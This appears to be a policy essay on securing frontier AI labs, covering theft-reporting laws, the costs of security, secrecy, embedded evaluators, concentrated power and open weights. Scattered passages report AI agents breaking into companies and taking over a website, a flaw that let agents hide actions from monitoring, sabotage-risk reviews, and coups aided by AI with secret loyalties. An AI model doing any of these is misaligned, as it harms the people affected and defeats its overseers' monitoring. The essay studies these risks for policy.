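A theft of weights may not be reportable in California. The law requires developers to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or to alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But unauthorised access to weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and hurt nobody, the theft would not meet that definition. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, which is tiny for a company like Anthropic. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* puts the company's stock market value at about $1.3 trillion.

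New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have treated a theft of weights as a safety incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

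The European Union has the strongest of the three laws. Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order a model off the European market.

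The EU's code of practice from July 2025 partly explains what "adequate" means. A company that signs it must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any others the company expects. A draft from March 2025 set RAND's third level as the minimum, but the final text doesn't specify a level. If the December ratings are right, OpenAI and Anthropic would have struggled to meet the draft's minimum.

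Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which someone copies a model's weights, within five days of learning of it, even if no one has been hurt. This is the clearest duty to report a theft in any of these rules, but it doesn't cover breaches that a company never notices.

The code also exempts a model from its security measures if a publicly downloadable model is more capable, which eases the requirements on a lab's older models. The exemption follows the argument that open-weight models limit the harm from a leak and, like that argument, fails when a model is unusually good at something dangerous.

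Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign, including Chinese ones that offer their models in Europe, must still comply with the AI Act and show in some other way that they do.

### What Washington has left to the companies

American federal law mostly addresses the theft itself rather than the lab's security. Prosecutors won Linwei Ding's conviction under a statute that protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. This gives a lab some legal reason to guard its methods, but a court would normally examine those measures only after a theft.

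The government came closest to a rule on weights in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued an export regulation. It would have required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries. The Trump administration dropped it that May, two days before companies had to comply.

The existing arrangements are voluntary. Anthropic is one of several leading developers that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement with President Trump to police their own models. Amodei notes that the accord encourages steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators.

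He now wants Congress to go further. Companies would have to assess security risks, along with the risks from misaligned models and poor monitoring, before they train a leading model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and a regulator could block training or deployment if the risk was unacceptable. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested letting a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is warranted.

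This proposal is stronger than the one in Anthropic's June framework for federal legislation (Anthropic, 2026). Under the transparency part of that framework, developers would publish test results, a safety framework and a risk report at least every six months. Readers can't easily judge a lab's security from published documents, because the details they would need would also help an attacker. A power to block training doesn't depend on publication, since an inspector can see those details in confidence.

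thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could write the requirement so that an unwilling company couldn't game it. For security, there is a partial answer in RAND's list. An outside team that attacks the lab and gets the weights has produced a result that is hard to argue with, however well written the company's report is. A law could require such tests every year and make permission to train the next model depend on fixing what they find.

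### Whether the defences will arrive in time

On Anthropic's own timeline, very capable AI could arrive before the security the company recommends for it. In its roadmap, the company calls it plausible that AI could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027". It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the target date for its main security goal is July 2027. Even meeting that goal in full might not bring the company to SL4, the level it recommends for such models. The SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, and Nevo's government programme would take two to three years once started.

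Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November, so money is no longer its main obstacle. RAND's fourth security level calls for about 100 security staff, and the company has just moved more people than that at once. Time is scarcer, as are people who know how states attack, most of whom learned it in government. World Journal reports that experts attribute the gaps partly to competition and the lack of government involvement, as well as cost.

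No lab can bring all its systems up to SL4 in a few months, so the strongest unreleased models come first. Rivals have nothing like them, and few people need to use them. A lab can put those weights on a restricted cluster with a physical limit on outgoing data long before it can protect the machines that serve millions of customers. Anthropic's new clusters appear to follow this order. The company could make the claim much easier to believe by letting the NSA, or a testing team with similar skills, try to get the weights out before pretraining starts in January.

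## What does strong security cost, and whom could it harm?

Anthropic's six-week delay gives some idea of how much time a lab can lose to security. WPXI reports that Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the American labs are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. On those figures, the delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. Investors seemed untroubled, since the company's shares rose 15.9% that day.

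### Speed

Strict rules make work harder for as long as they are in force, whereas a delay ends. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the two lowest levels of protection for a lab's methods to add little burden. Staff begin to notice the constraints at the third level, and the top two levels change how the whole organisation works. At the fourth, for example, employees have to report their relationships and take compulsory holidays, because a stand-in may notice something the usual person has been hiding. At the fifth, the rules allow no exceptions, even when systems are down.

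The experts in that study disagreed about whether a particular lab's secrets were worth the disruption these measures would cause. Neither side generally denied that strong security was needed or that it was expensive.

Whether security is worth the slower research depends partly on how much it reduces the risk of theft. In a rough example with invented numbers, a lab is seven months ahead of a foreign rival that advances at the lab's normal pace, and a theft would cut that lead by six months. If security slows the lab's research by 10%, the lab is certain to lose 1.2 months of lead a year. Counting only the lead, the security is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of a theft by more than 1.2 ÷ 6, or 20 percentage points.

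| Slowdown in research | Lead lost each year | Cut in the yearly chance of theft needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | About a week | 4 percentage points |
| 5% | 0.6 months | 10 percentage points |
| 10% | 1.2 months | 20 percentage points |
| 25% | 3 months | 50 percentage points |

Security keys and managed laptops probably pass this test easily. A programme that slows the lab by a quarter passes only if theft is likely and the programme would make it much less likely. The test leaves out the harm a thief could do with the model, and that harm is a reason to accept a larger slowdown.

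It also leaves out domestic competitors. If an American competitor is two months behind and spends nothing on security, a 10% slowdown lets it overtake the careful lab after 20 months. A company with poor security would then have the most capable model, which is what the careful lab was trying to prevent. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo says security experts at major labs have told him that China has probably already penetrated the labs, and that the measures most likely to work would slow the labs down against competitors. These remarks are anonymous and second-hand, but they are consistent with the labs' incentive to avoid falling behind.

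A rule that binds every American lab would remove most of this penalty. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, Amodei's legislative proposals include a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a waiting period of only 14 days on its own. The difference gives a rough idea of how much more caution a company might accept if its competitors had to accept it too.

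Such a rule would not bind China. Amodei answers, in thezvi's summary, that the United States has other ways to restrain Chinese developers and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. That seems right for precautions that cause delays of weeks, but many years of a 25% slowdown would erase a six-month lead.

A lab can also start with the protections that disrupt work least. Guarding the weights mostly affects the few people who handle them, whereas guarding methods restricts what hundreds of researchers may discuss, and with whom. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect guarding methods to conflict more with productivity.

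### What outsiders can no longer see

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that secrecy would make advanced AI more dangerous. The group guesses that the public typically hears of a leading lab's new capability three to nine months after the lab first has it, and expects labs to lengthen that gap as they approach AGI. If a lab also divides its staff into sealed teams, a few dozen people will have to judge whether its newest system is trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials will decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Those executives and officials will be reluctant to consult outside experts, because anyone they consult might leak.

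Labs already keep quiet about incidents even when announcing them promptly would tell a spy little. In September 2026 Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials kept secret an incident in which the company's agents took over a German website.

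Employees who want to warn the public face a related problem. In a 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", staff of leading AI companies wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns, as The Hill reported. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. The letter asked for an anonymous way to reach the company's board, regulators and an independent expert body, according to Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency*, and none of those recipients needs a copy of the weights.

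Strict security could make such warnings harder to give. At the third level for methods, employees sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment, and at the fourth the lab reviews what they publish. The fourth level also includes "canary traps", in which the lab plants false information and watches where it turns up. If each group gets a slightly different version, the lab can tell which group a leak came from. These traps can expose an employee talking to a journalist about a safety problem as easily as one talking to a foreign agent.

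However, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list whistleblower reporting and protection as a security measure, and introduce it at the second level, before any of these controls. An employee who can safely complain to a regulator has less reason to take documents to the press.

Defences against distillation can also hinder researchers. Labs hide their models' written reasoning from customers because it is useful for training a competing model, but that reasoning is one of the best places to look for signs of misalignment. A lab's monitoring may flag someone who probes a model for dangerous behaviour as an attacker. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* introduces an open letter that asked companies to give good-faith researchers legal and technical protection.

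Keeping outsiders away can weaken security. In a three-week pilot at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, two outside researchers found a flaw that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Earlier that year, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

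### Inspectors inside the building

A lab can protect its weights without hiding its conduct, most simply by letting a trusted outsider read what the public can't. For a review published in March 2026, Anthropic gave METR the full text of a report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage the company's work, and METR assessed whether Anthropic was right to leave parts out of the public version. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

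Embedded evaluators go further by working inside the company. The terms have varied a good deal:

| Arrangement in 2026 | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI with METR and Redwood Research, July to August | One researcher from each, escorted, using OpenAI devices that never left the building | A broad summary only, which OpenAI could redact without the evaluators being free to say so |
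| Anthropic with METR, from October | Six people with company laptops, offices and much the same tools as Anthropic's risk team | No prior approval, and METR may publicly dispute redactions |
| OpenAI with Apollo Research, from November | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and records | Two reports, which OpenAI may redact, though Apollo may explain how this affects its conclusions |

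The October terms for METR's access to Anthropic's models are the best so far. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says that Anthropic may remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of a model's architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, the company compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks. The comparison is a little generous to Anthropic, because a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't ask its inspectors to leave.

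Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise of employee-like access.

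Trade secrets are the main obstacle to independent review. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, according to people familiar with the negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over evaluators' publications. Both companies disputed parts of that account. They worried that evaluators might take what they learned to a rival, and one proposal was to bar anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. A person who had dealt with the labs said that the information a lab most wants to protect can be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

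That overlap has already affected what the public learns. In its October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR said that examples withheld from the public version had led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR and Redwood told Reuters that, while drafting their report on OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, they had considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators again. They said OpenAI's redactions had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, but an inspector who depends on the company's goodwill will always worry about not being invited back.

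Evaluators also add some risk of theft. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run publicly available models, and others later probed its systems, though METR (2026) believes they reached nothing sensitive. Company laptops and supervised rooms reduce this risk without restricting what evaluators may conclude. Protecting evaluators' independence requires separate rules. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

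The AI Futures Project wants much more openness than any of these arrangements provides, though labs would still keep the model weights secure. Labs would publish their best internal test scores and their full argument for why their systems are safe. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to the models a lab uses internally, and employees could criticise the safety argument in public without permission.

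This can help rivals even if the weights never leak. Ten thousand accounts give them many chances to distill the model, and a rival that learns what is possible can run fewer experiments. AI Futures Project replies that China will find out anyway, as the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project while most of Congress knew nothing. That reply becomes weaker as security improves, since it depends on spies getting in. The case for publishing safety arguments doesn't depend on that reply, because explaining why a model is safe rarely helps anyone build one.

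### Who holds the keys

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he wanted "the people with good values controlling more of the more powerful AI systems". Strong security doesn't ensure this, because it protects a model for whoever runs the lab, including someone who plans to misuse it.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar explain why this could matter more than it did with earlier technologies. Anyone trying to seize a country has always needed many helpers, such as soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to keep things running, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems can do this work, the plotters need fewer people. A group with sole access to the best systems could also use them to plan, persuade and hack while everyone else has weaker ones. Secret loyalties built into models that other people use would extend the group's influence further.

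AI Futures Project adds that the group doesn't have to begin with bad intentions. Its leaders might fear a trial over their earlier reckless decisions and ask their AI how to avoid one. The author once thought the best protection was for good people to reach AGI first, but now thinks even good people would be tempted.

This forecast is about systems that may never exist, but it points to a real conflict in security design. A lab that trusts fewer people with everything is better protected against spies, but less protected against abuse by its own leaders. Nevo's calculation showed that a leak becomes much less likely when fewer people can reach the weights. Fewer people also means a lower chance that someone reports abuse. If each person who knows of a serious abuse has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is over 99% with 50 people, 65% with ten and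 41% with five.

The solution is to separate access to the weights from access to records of how the models are used. Very few people need to be able to copy the weights, but many more could see who is using the strongest models and for what. These records can contain secrets, so not every employee should read all of them. But an employee could learn from them that the chief executive had asked a model to plan a coup without being able to steal the model.

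If copying the weights, changing the training data or removing a safeguard requires several people's consent, neither a bribed engineer nor an ambitious executive can do it alone. This protection is much weaker if the executive appoints everyone who gives consent. A board member, an outside evaluator or a regulator could be one of the approvers, but this would slow decisions and give spies one more person to target.

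### What a government might ask in return

Labs have wanted official help for some time. In March 2025, Amodei said that some secrets worth $100 million were only a few lines of code, and that people were surely trying to steal them and might be succeeding. TechRider's *CEO-ul Anthropic susține că spioni din China încearcă să fure „secrete algoritmice”*, a Romanian article, reports that Anthropic had recommended that the government work with American intelligence agencies and their allies to strengthen labs' security.

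But intelligence agencies have their own interests. Amodei has called AI models "tools of global and national strategic consequence", and a government that agrees will want to influence how they are used.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how far that can go. Anthropic wanted a promise that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government would accept no limits, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the label two to one in September 2026, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

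*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. An army has reason to worry that a contractor might change or disable a system it relies on, as Shulman's code word example suggested. But a lab uses the same ability to correct a misaligned model and to enforce limits on its use. Both sides appealed to security and wanted opposite things. A federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

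The dispute concerned the terms on which the military could use Claude, so it shows what a government may demand of a lab, but not that it would demand the same in exchange for protection. An agency that helps by sending warnings or testing a lab's defences gains little control over the lab's models, but one that owns the data centre and vets the staff could eventually decide who uses them. Courts and legislators could set limits on such an arrangement beforehand, while the lab can still refuse.

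AI Futures Project describes a scenario in which the leaders of a secret project warn the president early on about Chinese spies and ask for help with security. If an employee later reported that the project was unsafe, the president would already be involved and might see the employee as a traitor. A duty to inform Congress, or a court that can hear secret complaints, would make such a report harder to dismiss.

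### The open-weight objection

Supporters of open-weight models suspect that closed labs use talk of security to get rid of free competition. The suspicion is understandable, since Anthropic sells access to a closed model and published the study showing how easily people could bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards.

Rescorla argues for open-weight models on security grounds. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't have to send its patients' data to the developer, though it still has to trust whoever trained the model. He therefore wants trusted developers to offer open-weight models as well as closed ones. The good open-weight models he lists come from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot. An American ban on publishing weights wouldn't withdraw those models, and would leave people who want to run their own with fewer alternatives to them.

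Open weights also spread power beyond a few companies and let researchers examine a model without asking permission. Most public knowledge of how to remove safeguards or plant a backdoor comes from experiments on models that anyone could download.

The best argument against open publication is that a developer can't take back a model that turns out to help people make biological weapons, and the benefits to hospitals and researchers don't cancel that risk. This is a reason to test models before publishing them, and perhaps to forbid the publication of a few, but not to treat openness itself as a security failure. California's law, for instance, requires a developer to describe how it protects unreleased weights, so a company can comply and still publish a model later.

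### How secrecy looks to a rival

Strong security at an AI lab could lead another state to speed up its own programme. If that state's intelligence service sees leading researchers disappear into a guarded, windowless building, it may assume the worst, even if the lab is only protecting itself from thieves. The Soviet physicist Flerov correctly inferred that the United States was working on an atomic bomb when American physicists stopped publishing on fission, but a similar inference about an AI lab could be wrong. Hidden progress is also one of the conditions that make a mutual slowdown harder to sustain in the racing models.

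Amodei's September plan ends with democratic governments trying to coordinate globally, including with authoritarian ones, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The plan also calls for stronger protection against theft. A state that agreed to slow down would want proof that the other side had slowed down too, and until now spying has provided rough evidence of this. The better labs get at keeping spies out, the more any agreement depends on official inspections.

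Inspections can work without revealing designs. Under the START treaties, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles while covers hid the warheads. An AI agreement might similarly let inspectors check how many chips a site has and whether they are training a large model, without showing them the weights or the training recipe. These checks would be harder than counting warheads, because the same chips can train a model one day and serve customers the next. Each side would also suspect the other's inspectors of spying, with some justification.

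Embedded evaluators could provide some of the necessary experience. Amodei expects them to make voluntary agreements between American companies easier to verify. Chinese officials have little reason to rely on an American non-profit that works in Anthropic's offices, so an international agreement would need inspectors both sides accept. Labs now designing isolated sites could plan for such inspections, which would be much cheaper than adapting a finished building.

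### Security itself, or one way of doing it?

Slower work is the only drawback that comes entirely from security itself. Every extra check takes somebody's time. Common rules and a sensible order of work can reduce the delay, but at some point another layer of security will slow work too much to justify the protection it adds. The worry about concentrated power also comes partly from security itself, because restricting access gives power to the people who still have it. But a lab or a legislature can decide who those people are and what they can do alone.

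The other objections are to particular choices about how to secure a lab. A lab can guard its weights closely and still report its accidents, admit inspectors and protect employees who complain. A government can help defend a lab without taking control of its models, and can punish theft without banning publication. These choices are easiest to make before the security measures are in place, because insiders can later cite security as a reason not to change them.
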